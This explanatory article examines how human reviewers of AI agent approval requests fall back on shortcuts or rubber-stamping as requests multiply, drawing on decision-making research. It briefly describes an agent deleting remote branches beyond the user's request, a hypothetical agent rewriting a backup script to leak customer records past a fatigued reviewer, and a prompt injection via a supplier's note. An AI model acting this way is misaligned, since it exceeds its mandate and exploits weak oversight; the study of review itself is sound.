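# How human reviewers of AI agent actions turn to shortcuts as requests grow in number and complexity

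## What an approval request asks of a reviewer

In an approval request, an AI agent pauses to ask a person to allow or deny something it proposes to do, such as running a command, carrying out a plan or merging a code change. This person, the reviewer, may be the agent's user or someone whose job is to answer such requests. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found some form of approval step in 15. How much protection this step gives depends on what reviewers do with the requests, particularly whether they keep examining them when there are a great many or when each one is hard to understand.

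### How an agent stops and asks

An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with access to tools, which are software functions that fetch information, such as reading an email, or change something, such as making a bank transfer. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling such agents, describes how they work in a cycle. A control program, the harness, gives the model the task and the history so far. The model replies with the next tool call or ends the task. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the history and repeats the cycle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop to decide whether a system counts as an agent. Because the model picks each action in light of the last result, nobody writes the list of actions in advance, and the person who set the task often can't know what they will have to approve.

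A reviewer approves or rejects a tool call after the model chooses it and before the harness executes it. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for people who build agents, describes the sequence. The run records an interruption instead of executing the call, returns a saved state, waits for somebody to approve or reject the call, and then resumes from where it stopped. The state can stay in storage during the wait, so the mechanism doesn't require a quick answer. Any hurry comes mostly from a person who wants the work finished.

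LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a reviewer approve a tool call, edit it first, reject it with feedback, or answer it directly if it is a question. Most end-user products offer fewer options. Wang and colleagues found that the usual choice is to allow or deny, with an option to remember the answer, and that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do without asking.

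An agent's settings determine which actions trigger a request. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex in its standard setup edits files and runs commands freely inside the project folder, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that asks before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. Current versions normally start interactive sessions in "auto mode" instead, where a second model checks actions in the user's place. This is a form of automated screening, in which a model or rule approves some requests and blocks the rest or passes them to a person.

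### Actions, plans and finished changes

Reviewers are most often asked to approve a single action, typically one shell command. They also tend to see less information about single actions than about anything else they review. Wang and colleagues describe prompts that show only the raw command, and some that show little more than a request for permission.

A plan describes work that the agent has yet to do. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally edits no source code until the user accepts it. The user can accept and let auto mode check the steps, accept and review every edit by hand, or send the agent back to plan further. The user is therefore deciding both whether the plan is good and how many requests will follow, but can't confirm at that point that each later command will match the plan.

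When an agent has finished a code change, the reviewer decides whether to accept it. The reviewer usually sees a diff, a line-by-line display of what the agent added and removed, often inside a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. OpenAI advises users to treat Codex's changes like anyone else's by testing them, reading the diff and writing down the reasons for decisions. This takes longer than pressing a key to approve an action, but the reviewer can run the code before accepting it, which isn't possible in quite the same way with a deletion.

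### One request and six facts

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that a machine's disk is nearly full and asks it to free some space. The agent looks around and then asks to run this line:

`./backup.sh data/old && rm -rf data/old`

The first half of the command runs a script that uploads a backup of a directory. The second half deletes the directory and everything in it, but the `&&` means it runs only if the script exits with a success status. Six facts are relevant to whether the reviewer should approve the command.

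| Fact | A reassuring version | An alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| What the command does | The script uploads a copy and checks it | The script reports success even if the upload fails |
| Which files it touches | Old logs that nobody reads | Last year's customer records |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Someone can restore the directory from the backup | No usable copy remains |
| Whether the user asked for it | The developer named `data/old` | The developer asked only for "some space" |
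| Where data goes | The company's own storage | A public file-sharing site |
| Test or live system | A throwaway test machine | A server that customers depend on |

The command in an approval request can reveal almost nothing about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of agents damaging users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a reviewer has to open the script behind `./backup.sh` to find out where it uploads files.

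It is also easy to get wrong what the user asked for, whether a resource is shared, and where data is going. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a logged incident at the company in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent moved to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. It also describes agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that uploading the same code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public.

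The division into six considerations is not standard. OpenAI describes an automated reviewer for Codex that considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that permission decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, the environment, and how familiar the agent was. The lists overlap heavily except for familiarity, which comes from the reviewer's past experience with the agent and is only indirect evidence of what the current command will do.

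### Weighing, vetoes and familiarity

In a compensatory review, the reviewer weighs all the relevant facts, so a good point can offset a bad one. A crude version gives each fact a numerical weight. Suppose reversibility, the user's request and the destination each have a weight of 3, the files and the surroundings 2 each, and the workings of the command 1. The reviewer adds the weights of the reassuring facts, subtracts those of the alarming ones, and allows the request if the total is above zero. (The weights are invented, and real facts affect one another, since a good backup makes the deletion less serious.) Now suppose the company's storage discards uploads after a day, so the deletion is permanent in practice, but the other five facts are reassuring. The total is 11 minus 3, or 8, and the reviewer allows the request. Permanently losing some old logs on a test machine, at the owner's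 request, does no great harm.

In a noncompensatory review, one fact can settle the decision regardless of the others. A reviewer who follows the rule "Deny anything irreversible" treats irreversibility as a veto and denies the same request. Weighing the facts can have the same effect if one weight is large enough. If reversibility has a weight of 12 and the other five facts have a combined weight of 11, they can never outweigh it.

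Some reviewers treat a single fact as enough to refuse a request. Among the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 56.1% would never grant administrator rights, and 23.4% would never allow deletion. Codex has a similar rule, but it leaves the decision to the reviewer. It always asks for approval when an outside tool is labeled "destructive", even if the tool is also labeled "read-only".

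A veto can stop useful work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people set standing rules for whole categories of consequence. Three of the categories contained both actions the task required and actions that went too far, so "never" would have blocked required actions and "allow" would have let excessive ones through.

A shortcut can also bias a reviewer towards approval. Our developer may have approved `./backup.sh` all morning and now follow the rule "allow anything that looks familiar". This rule again relies on a single feature, and familiarity isn't one of the six facts. Suppose the agent rewrote the script an hour ago, so that it now sends customer records from a live server to a public site. The line on the screen looks the same as before, so a developer following the rule would allow it. A reviewer who checked the six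 facts would deny it, because with the weights above, the user's request and the existence of a copy add 6 and the other four facts subtract 8. A reviewer using the veto might also allow it, if they apply the veto only to the deletion and forget that nobody can reliably take back a published file.

Both rules are heuristics, meaning decision rules that save effort by ignoring some of the available information. A heuristic isn't an error by definition, and it needn't be lax. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) reviews research in which ignoring part of the information gave more accurate judgments than weighing all of it, for instance where outcomes are hard to predict and past cases are few. It is an open question whether approval requests are that kind of setting.

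The same questions in the same order can make a reviewer strict or lenient, depending on which answers lead straight to a decision. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a decision tree that sorts heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions, and that can stop after the first. A reviewer could treat the deletion request the same way, asking whether anyone can undo it, whether the user asked for it, and whether the data stays inside the company. If any "no" leads straight to denial, the reviewer denies seven of the eight possible combinations of answers. If any "yes" leads straight to approval, the reviewer denies only one. Trees that mix the two rules deny five or three.

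Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, connected these trees to signal-detection theory, which treats separately how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily they give one of the two answers. A tree's questions and their order determine how well it distinguishes the cases, and its choice of exits determines how readily it gives one answer. They also cite a study of 342 bail hearings in two London courts, where a tree with three questions predicted the judges' decisions better than a model that weighed all 25 available facts. The tree they show for one court is a shortcut that leans hard towards the severe answer, because the judge imposes restrictions or custody if the prosecution asked for them, or if an earlier court or the police had already imposed them.

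### More requests and harder requests

High volume or complexity might push a reviewer to take shortcuts instead of weighing each request. Volume is the number of requests a reviewer must answer in a given time. Complexity is the number of facts that bear on one request and how hard those facts are to establish.

Wang and colleagues estimate that one instruction to rework a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts if the agent asks about every step. Anthropic puts the number of decisions at dozens or hundreds a day, and the users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* who switched approvals off were avoiding hundreds of prompts in a session. These figures are for people who approve each step, and automated screening reduces them considerably.

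How complex a request is has little to do with how long it looks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Partway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all in order, and the reason to reject the request is the copying that happened several steps earlier.

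In one experiment, with 20 people on each version of the prompt, the median decision took 16 seconds when the prompt gave a short description of the action. It took 39 seconds when the prompt also gave the exact details of the call, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. At those speeds, a hundred requests would take about 27 minutes or about 65. Nobody in the study answered a hundred requests, but the calculation shows how the total workload multiplies with the number of requests and the time each one takes. A reviewer willing to spend 39 seconds on one request may not spend that long on the hundredth.

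### What might give way under load

Rubber-stamping is approving a request without an examination that could have led to a denial. It differs from using a heuristic, even a lax one. A developer who allows any command that looks familiar still has to look at it, and would respond differently to an unfamiliar one. A reviewer who is rubber-stamping never takes in the screen, and so would also approve a plainly dangerous request. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish, because after a few hundred prompts nearly everything looks familiar.

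So the question whether reviewers "fall back on shortcuts" under load is really about three possible changes, and they would show up differently.

The developer's method of review may change from opening the script and checking the destination to reading only the directory name. They then still deny harmful requests when the name reveals the harm, but approve those whose harm lies in the destination.

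The developer may check the same facts as before but need a stronger reason to deny a request, perhaps because each denial delays the work. The developer then denies fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, but could still describe what each request involved.

Or the reviewer may stop looking, in which case the answer no longer depends on the content of the request at all.

Approval counts alone can't distinguish these three possibilities. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Any of the three could produce that rate, and so could careful reviewers who receive almost nothing but harmless requests. The company also reports that users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently don't approve everything. But that figure is hard to interpret too, because users also reject a plan to ask for a better one. To tell the possibilities apart, we would need a record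 of what the reviewer looked at before answering.

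## What information-search experiments found as choices grew larger

Psychologists have collected records of this kind since the 1970s, mostly from people choosing apartments, cars or gambles. In a method called process tracing, they record what people look at, in what order and for how long, or what they say aloud, to infer how they decide. *Process-Tracing Methods in Decision Making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck et al., 2017) defines the data as "time-dependent, predecisional observations", meaning that they unfold over time and come before the choice.

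In a typical experiment, a person chooses one of several options described by the same attributes. For apartments, these might be rent, noise and distance to work. The final choice shows little about how the person made it. Someone who takes apartment B may have weighed its noise against its low rent, or may have ruled out everything above a certain rent, leaving only B. Similarly, a count of approvals shows little about how a reviewer decided on each request.

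### Cards, boxes, eyes and speech

An information board is a grid of face-down cards with a row for each option and a column for each attribute. Each card gives one fact, such as the rent of apartment B. A participant turns over as many cards as they like, in any order, and then chooses an option. The researcher records which cards the participant turned over and when.

Mouselab runs information-search experiments on a computer. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) describe a screen of closed boxes, each of which opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves. The program records the order of the openings and times them to a sixtieth of a second. They estimate that moving between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so the pace depends mainly on how long people take to decide where to look next. In one of their experiments,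 people with no deadline opened boxes an average of 35 times before choosing. The screen had only 20 boxes, so they evidently reopened some, and the number of openings therefore doesn't show what share of the information a person saw.

In eye-tracking experiments, researchers leave all the information visible instead of hiding it in closed boxes, and record where the person looks. In an early study, Russo and Rosen had people choose among six used cars and looked for times when a person's gaze went from one car to another and back. They took this as a sign that the person was comparing the two, and checked that interpretation against what people said about their choices.

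Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008) compared Mouselab with eye tracking in *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* and found only minor differences in how people searched and how they later described their strategies. A drawback of both methods is that a tidy grid may suggest to people which facts to consider. Reviewers of agent actions rarely get such a grid. The relevant facts may be spread across a script, a log and the original instructions, and reviewers must first think to look for them.

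In the remaining method, people say whatever comes to mind while they decide (a concurrent protocol) or report it afterwards (a retrospective protocol). Researchers then have to sort the transcript into categories, which takes a long time.

### Reading a strategy off a grid

Researchers usually reduce a search to a few numbers. Koele and Westenberg (1995) set out three standard ones in *A compensation index for multiattribute decision strategies*.

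Depth is the share of the information that the person opened. Variability is how unevenly they searched across options, and to get it, researchers work out the share opened for each option and take the standard deviation of those shares. The search-pattern index describes the order of the search:

(moves within an option − moves within an attribute) ÷ (moves within an option + moves within an attribute)

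A move within an option goes from one fact about an apartment to another fact about the same apartment, while a move within an attribute goes from one apartment's rent to another's. The index runs from +1 for someone who reads option by option to −1 for someone who reads attribute by attribute. Moves that change both the option and the attribute don't count.

Suppose someone is choosing among three apartments, each described by four attributes. The numbers in this grid give the order in which they open the boxes.

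| | Rent | Noise | Distance | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment A | 1 | 4 | | |
| Apartment B | 2 | 5 | | |
| Apartment C | 3 | | | |

They look at all three rents, drop C as too expensive, compare the noise at A and B, drop B, and take A. They have opened 5 of the 12 boxes, so depth is 0.42. The shares of boxes opened for the three apartments are 50%, 50% and 25%, which gives a variability of 0.12. All three moves that count are within an attribute, so the index is −1.

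This is the search we would expect from elimination by aspects, a rule on which the person takes the most important attribute, drops every option that misses a cutoff, and goes on to the next attribute until one option is left. Three other rules would leave different traces on the same grid:

| Rule | How the person searches | Depth | Variability | Pattern index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Reads everything about A, then B, then C, and gives each a total score | 1.00 | 0 | +1 |
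| Additive difference | Compares all three on each attribute in turn and adds up the differences | 1.00 | 0 | −1 |
| Conjunctive | Reads one apartment at a time and rejects it at the first unacceptable fact (here after two facts for A and three for B, while C passes all four) | 0.75 | 0.20 | +1 |
| Elimination by aspects | As in the grid above | 0.42 | 0.12 | −1 |

The linear and additive difference rules are compensatory, and the other two are noncompensatory. Under a noncompensatory rule, someone who rejects an apartment because of its rent gives it no credit for being quiet and may never find out that it is.

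Koele and Westenberg point out that low variability, which researchers had often treated as the mark of compensatory choice, can also come from a very limited search. A person who turns over a single card for each option has a variability of zero but has hardly weighed anything. They therefore multiply depth by one minus twice the variability, which gives a score near 1 only when someone has searched a lot and evenly. On our grid, the two compensatory rules score 1, the conjunctive search 0.44 and the elimination 0.32. Someone who looks only at the three rents scores 0.25.

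### More options: screen first, weigh later

Much of the later work builds on an experiment John Payne published in 1976. He asked people to choose among apartments, varied the number of apartments and attributes, and recorded what information people looked up and what they said as they decided. With only two apartments, people searched in the way needed to weigh attributes against each other. With more, they turned to rules like elimination by aspects and the conjunctive rule. Payne (1982) reports in his review, *Contingent Decision Behavior*, that the effect held for 17 of the 18 people.

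The pattern was less consistent in Payne and Braunstein's study of gambles, where it held for 14 of 25. One possible reason is that the attributes of a gamble depend on each other. A large prize means little until you know the chance of winning it, which makes it harder to reject a gamble based on one number. Payne's review also mentions an experiment by Rosen and Rosenkoetter, who found that people worked more option by option when the attributes were interdependent. If that is the explanation, it matters for approval requests, where the facts also depend on each other. For example, the risk of a deletion depends on whether there is a backup.

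In both experiments, people also differed greatly in whether they searched by option or by attribute. They searched somewhat more by attribute as the number of options grew, but Payne considered this tendency weaker than the shift away from compensatory rules.

In an eye-tracking study, however, Russo and Rosen found that people choosing among six cars spent most of the process comparing cars in pairs, largely picking whichever pairs were convenient to compare. They didn't run the comparisons as a knockout, dropping the loser of each pair. So a larger set of options doesn't lead everyone to choose by elimination, though people in the study did change strategy when the task changed.

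Richard Olshavsky's 1979 experiment also varied the number of options and attributes, and Payne's review reports the same shift away from weighing when there were more options. But people can screen the options first and then weigh those that are left.

In 1995, Koele and Westenberg cited two overviews from the early 1990s and said there was "clear evidence" that people use two-phase strategies in complex tasks. For example, someone choosing among a dozen apartments might rule out every one above a certain rent and then compare the remaining three carefully.

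The quality of the decision depends heavily on what people screen on. If the rent limit is real, the person loses nothing by ignoring how quiet the expensive apartments are. If it is a rough habit, they may eliminate the best apartment early on, and comparing the other three carefully won't correct that mistake.

### More attributes: same rule, more selective attention

The experiments made choices more complex by adding options or by adding attributes, and the two changes had different effects. The popular summary of this research, that people simplify when a choice becomes complex, leaves out this difference.

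Payne's 1976 experiment found no evidence that the number of attributes changed people's strategies. In Olshavsky's experiment, people given more attributes used the same choice rule but were more selective about which attributes they attended to. In his review, Payne therefore considers the evidence that complexity changes how people evaluate options to be strong for the number of options but weaker for the number of attributes.

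Payne also covers older experiments in which people got more information about each option. Their answers generally became more variable and their choices got worse, while their confidence rose. He suggests that selective attention may explain the first two effects, since a person who takes in a different part of the information each time will answer differently.

An approval request becomes complex mainly when more facts bear on it, which is closer to adding attributes than to adding options. If Olshavsky's result carries over, a reviewer with a complicated request won't necessarily adopt a veto. They might keep weighing the facts but give some of them little or no weight.

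This can be enough to let a harmful request through. In the earlier example of the rewritten backup script, the reassuring facts added 6 and the alarming ones subtracted 8, so a reviewer who weighed everything denied the request. If the reviewer has so much else to read that they leave out the destination, which mattered most and had a weight of 3, the alarming facts subtract only 5. The total becomes +1, and the reviewer allows the upload. The reviewer is still trading good points against bad ones and could give a sensible account of the decision.

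Variability across options wouldn't reveal this selectivity. On the apartment grid, someone who checks the rent and noise of all three apartments, but never the distance or size, has searched each apartment equally. The selectivity appears only when we compare attributes. Payne and colleagues do this in their Mouselab experiments by calculating how unevenly people divide their time among attributes and how much of it goes to the most important one. A single approval request has no other option to compare it with, so variability across options is uninformative. A researcher would have to record which facts the reviewer opened and which they skipped.

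### Do experts do it too?

Most participants in these experiments were making consumer choices, often in areas where they had no special skill. A professional might have a settled method and stick to it however long the list gets. Biggs, Bedard and colleagues (1985) saw reason to expect this of experienced lenders, and tested it in *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*.

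Eleven loan officers thought aloud as they used information boards to choose among companies applying for loans. The researchers varied the similarity of the companies' profiles and the size of the task, meaning the number of options, attributes or both. As the task grew, the officers' behavior changed in a way consistent with more use of noncompensatory strategies, much as consumers' behavior had.

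A sample of eleven officers is too small to show how common or how large the shift is among experts, but it is enough to make it doubtful that experience protects against the shift. The officers were also choosing among applicants, which is a different task from ruling on a single application.

Similarity had the opposite effect, with officers using compensatory strategies more when the companies looked alike. This makes sense if officers screen by cutoffs, because a cutoff that all the companies pass, or all fail, doesn't narrow the list, so the officer has to weigh the details. When both features varied, the officers seemed to deal with them one after the other instead of together.

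The same people relied more on weighing when the companies were hard to tell apart and more on screening when there was more to get through, so a bigger task didn't use up some general capacity for careful weighing. Most of the explanations psychologists have proposed involve effort, accuracy and time.

### What a search record can't settle

All of these inferences use what people looked at to work out how they combined it. The main objection to the method is that search records don't establish how people combined the facts. Reisen and colleagues call the lack of direct data on this a major weakness.

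On the apartment grid, a person could open all 12 boxes, one apartment at a time, and then take the cheapest apartment. Their record would be identical to that of someone using the linear rule, even though they ignored three quarters of what they read. A person who weighs everything could also leave a record that looks like elimination. If apartment C's rent is so high that nothing about its noise, distance or size could make up for it, they can stop reading about C once they see the rent, and in this case both rules reject C.

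Koele and Westenberg accept most of this. They argue that a known strategy determines the measures, but that inferring a named strategy from the measures is "only a more or less plausible generalization". Their simulation gives another reason for caution. It used a strategy that rejects an option at its first score at or below a threshold, then picks the remaining option with the highest average. They ran this strategy three times on the same grid of six options and six attributes, filled with random scores from 3 to 9, and changed only the threshold.

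| Reject at a score of | Depth | Variability | Compensation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or lower | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 or lower | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

Each threshold led to a different final choice. The simulated person opens more information when the threshold is more lenient, because fewer facts are bad enough to end the search. If a reviewer stops at the first good reason to deny a request, and gradually needs a stronger reason, they could therefore seem to be getting more thorough even though they are becoming more lenient.

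Böckenholt and Hynan (1994), in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy*, calculated how the search-pattern index behaves when people open boxes at random, and found that it can lead to wrong conclusions about how people search. The grid's shape alone can change the index. With two options and four attributes, each box shares its option with three other boxes and its attribute with one, so random moves give an index of about +0.5. With 12 options and four attributes, each box still shares its option with three others but shares its attribute with 11, and random moves give about −0.57. Someone with no strategy would therefore seem to switch from reading by option to reading by attribute just because the list got longer.

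That weakens the finding that people search more by attribute when there are more options, unless the researchers corrected for it. It has less effect on the evidence for a shift away from weighing, which doesn't depend only on the order of search. Payne had already judged that shift to be the stronger effect. Böckenholt and Hynan also proposed a replacement index.

Spoken protocols help because people can say what they did with a fact. "Too expensive, forget that one" is evidence that someone eliminated an option, while an open rent box shows only that they looked at the rent. Researchers have long disputed whether to believe such reports. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little or no access to their own higher mental processes. Ericsson and Simon replied that reports are informative if researchers collect them during the task or immediately afterwards. Russo, Johnson and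 Stephens found that people reporting afterwards forgot steps they had taken and described some they hadn't, and worried that talking during the task might alter the decision.

Some evidence eases that last worry. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* compared think-aloud records with a computer's log of what people opened. Thinking aloud slowed people down, but it didn't change how much information they looked at, the pattern of their search or the accuracy of their judgments.

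Reisen and colleagues also checked the accuracy of retrospective reports. Students made 30 choices, each among four mobile phones. Each student then worked with an experimenter to write down their strategy precisely enough for someone else to apply, and earned a Swiss franc for each of their choices that the written rule reproduced. One student's rule was to drop every phone without text messaging and a vibrating alert and then take the cheapest. Another counted how many of nine features each phone had. The written rules matched 73% of choices in one experiment and 67% in a second, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People could therefore describe much of what they had done, but their descriptions were wrong or incomplete for about three choices in ten.

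Most students mixed strategies. Of the 31 in the first experiment whose descriptions of their strategies were usable, 30 eliminated phones based on some attribute, 23 added up attributes, and 22 did both. Before seeing any phones, they had also picked out an average of about six of the 33 available attributes. Four phones is a short list, so if these descriptions are roughly right, people start screening well before a choice becomes large.

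## Why people switch: effort, accuracy and time

The loan officers in Biggs and Bedard's study weighed the details when the companies looked alike and screened more when the task grew. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson explain such changes as a trade-off between effort and accuracy. Every way of deciding takes some mental effort and has some chance of finding the best option, and people tend to pick the one that gives good accuracy for the effort in the situation they face. On this account, switching to a shortcut is a reasonable response to the task, and we could predict it if we knew how much effort each strategy takes and how accurate it is.

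Fully weighing a request obviously takes more effort than using a shortcut. Making a prediction from this requires measuring how much more effort it takes and how fast the difference grows.

### Counting the steps

Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, break strategies into a small common set of mental steps and measure a strategy's effort by the number of steps it needs. The steps are reading a fact, comparing two numbers, adding, multiplying a score by its importance, and eliminating something. One strategy also needs a step for taking a difference.

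Suppose someone is choosing among four options, each scored on five attributes that are weighted by importance. In full weighing, the person reads each attribute's weight and the option's score on it, multiplies them, and adds up the results. They repeat this for every option, keeping whichever has the highest total so far. The serious alternative that takes the least effort is the lexicographic rule, in which the person finds the most important attribute and picks the option that scores best on it.

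| Step | Full weighing | Lexicographic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 40 | 9 |
| Multiply | 20 | 0 |
| Add | 16 | 0 |
| Compare | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 79 | 16 |

Full weighing takes 40 reads for 20 scores because the person reads each score and looks up its weight again each time. The lexicographic rule takes five reads and four comparisons to find the heaviest weight, then four reads and three comparisons to find the best score, for a total of 16 steps. Bettman and colleagues also count eliminations under this rule, which brings the total to 19 if dropping each of the three losing options is a step.

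With *n* options and *m* attributes, the same counting rules give 4*nm* − 1 steps for full weighing and 2(*n* + *m*) − 2 for the lexicographic rule without eliminations. The steps for full weighing grow with the product of options and attributes, while those for the lexicographic rule grow only with their sum. Doubling both the options and the attributes in our example increases full weighing from 79 steps to 319, and the lexicographic rule from 16 to 34.

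These hand counts probably overstate how much effort the shortcut saves. Payne and colleagues ran a computer simulation that also counted moving to the next item and announcing the choice as steps. Full weighing took an average of 28 steps with two options and two attributes and 400 with eight of each, while the lexicographic rule went from about 21 to about 173. At the largest size, weighing took a little over twice as many steps as the shortcut, compared with more than eight times as many under the formulas above. The gap still widened as the number of options and attributes grew.

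The step counts don't fit all of the earlier evidence. Adding a fifth option to our example adds 20 steps to full weighing, and adding a sixth attribute adds 16, so effort alone should make people switch in either case. Yet in Payne's 1976 experiment, people changed strategy when he added options but not when he added attributes. Perhaps people given more attributes save effort by ignoring some of them, as Olshavsky's participants did, which reduces the number of steps without changing the rule.

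### Do step counts match time and felt effort?

To test the counts, Bettman and colleagues taught six strategies to seven adults. In each of six sessions, a participant chose among job candidates 20 times using one assigned strategy. The smallest choices had two candidates with two ratings each, and the largest had six candidates with four. Mouselab, the program with closed boxes on a screen, opened a box only if it was the next one to check under the assigned strategy. After each choice, the participant rated from 0 to 10 how difficult it was and how much effort it took.

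Step counts predicted time well. A model that let each kind of step have its own duration explained 84% of the variation in how long choices took, after allowing for differences between people and for practice. Counting only the facts a person read explained 75%. The results for felt effort were weaker, at 59% for the full set of steps and 56% for reading alone. Time and felt effort were only weakly correlated (0.29). Counting the facts a person must read therefore seems to predict how hard a choice will feel nearly as well as counting all the steps.

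The model's estimates were 1.19 seconds for reading, 0.84 for adding, 2.23 for multiplying, 0.09 for comparing and 1.80 for eliminating. The last two estimates are less reliable because comparing and eliminating usually occurred together, which makes their times hard to separate. At these speeds, the steps in our example would take about 106 seconds for full weighing and 17 for the lexicographic rule. Nobody in the study did full weighing quite like that in our example. Pilot tests had shown that people found more than four attributes extremely difficult, particularly with full weighing, so the study used no more than four. With six candidates and four ratings, full weighing took an average of 155 seconds and the lexicographic rule 47.

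*Cognitive Effort and Decision Making Strategies* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1986), an earlier report on the same experiment, also analyzed mistakes. People picked the wrong candidate for their assigned strategy in 11% of trials, even though the program controlled which boxes opened. Grid size and strategy predicted these mistakes slightly better than the step counts did. The researchers suspect that their list of steps misses some mental work, such as remembering which option is ahead.

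Because participants were told which strategy to use, the experiment shows that strategies differ in the effort they require, but not that people choose between them on that basis. A final session, in which participants could decide however they liked, offers only a hint that they do, since there were just seven of them. The three who were relatively slow at arithmetic spread their attention less evenly than the other four, which is consistent with greater use of noncompensatory rules.

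### How much accuracy a shortcut gives up

To measure accuracy, Payne and colleagues use a formula that goes back to Johnson and Payne (1984), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*:

relative accuracy = (value of the option chosen − average value of a random pick) ÷ (value of the best option − average value of a random pick)

An option's value is its weighted total. A score of 1 means the rule did as well as full weighing, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Bettman and colleagues' example of four job candidates also works for this formula. The weights are in brackets.

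| Candidate | Leadership (6) | Creativity (4) | Experience (2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 4 | 60 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 44 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 66 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 | 62 |

A random pick is worth 58 on average. Full weighing picks C in 47 steps. The lexicographic rule uses only leadership and also picks C, in 12 steps, so its relative accuracy is 1. Someone who picked D would score (62 − 58) ÷ (66 − 58), or 0.5. Someone who picked B would score −1.75, much worse than the average of 0 for a random pick.

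The formula defines full weighing as correct and assumes that the person knows exactly how much each attribute matters, so no shortcut can beat full weighing unless time runs out. A benchmark like this can't show when simple rules predict better than weighing everything, as they sometimes do in the research that Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier review.

The simulation ran ten rules, one of them random choice, on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. The problems had two, five or eight options and as many attributes, and the weights were either similar or very unequal. In some conditions the program stopped each rule after 150, 100 or 50 steps. It then took the best option so far or, for rules that work by ruling options out, picked at random from those left. Here are six of the rules, with no limit and with the strictest one:

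| Rule | Average steps, no limit | Similar weights: no limit | Similar weights: 50 steps | Unequal weights: no limit | Unequal weights: 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 160 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal weights (add the scores, ignore importance) | 85 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 88 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
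| Elimination, then weighing the last few | 105 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Satisficing (take the first option that passes every cutoff) | 49 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Without a time limit, a well-chosen shortcut loses surprisingly little accuracy. When one attribute matters far more than the others, looking only at that attribute (the lexicographic rule) gets 90% of the possible improvement over chance in less than half the steps. But the best shortcut depends on the problem. When the attributes have similar weights, the lexicographic rule gets only 69%, and adding up the scores works better.

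The problems in the table could include options that were worse than another on every attribute. When Payne and colleagues removed such options, satisficing did barely better than chance, and the accuracy of the equal-weights rule fell to 0.41 when the attributes had similar weights and 0.27 when they had unequal ones. The lexicographic rule's accuracy barely changed. So the weaker shortcuts get much of their accuracy from avoiding plainly bad options.

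As time limits tighten, full weighing loses accuracy slowly at first and then sharply. When the attributes had similar weights, it scored 0.91 with a limit of 150 steps and 0.80 with 100, still well ahead of elimination by aspects, but only 0.28 with 50. A person who weighs one option at a time may run out of time before looking at the others. Elimination by aspects starts by checking every option on the most important attribute, so it provides some information about all of them early on. Someone who cares only about accuracy should therefore keep weighing under mild pressure and give it up only when time is very short.

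### What people did as time shrank

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people behave this way. Sixteen undergraduates each made 40 choices among four gambles, and could win up to $9.99 on one of them. Half the choices had no time limit, and the rest had a limit of 15 seconds. People in pilot tests took about 50 seconds when they weren't hurried. A second experiment, with ten other students, used a 25-second limit.

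| | No limit | 25 seconds | No limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 37.3 | 23.2 | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Seconds per box | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 31% | 33% | 37% | 40% |
| Change in search pattern | | none | | slightly more by attribute |

With 25 seconds, people sped up and perhaps concentrated a little more on the most likely outcome, but they didn't change how they searched. With 15 seconds, they sped up more, became more selective, and moved towards comparing the gambles on one attribute at a time. From this, the researchers suggest that people first try to do the same thing faster, then select which information to look at, and switch to another strategy only if those aren't enough.

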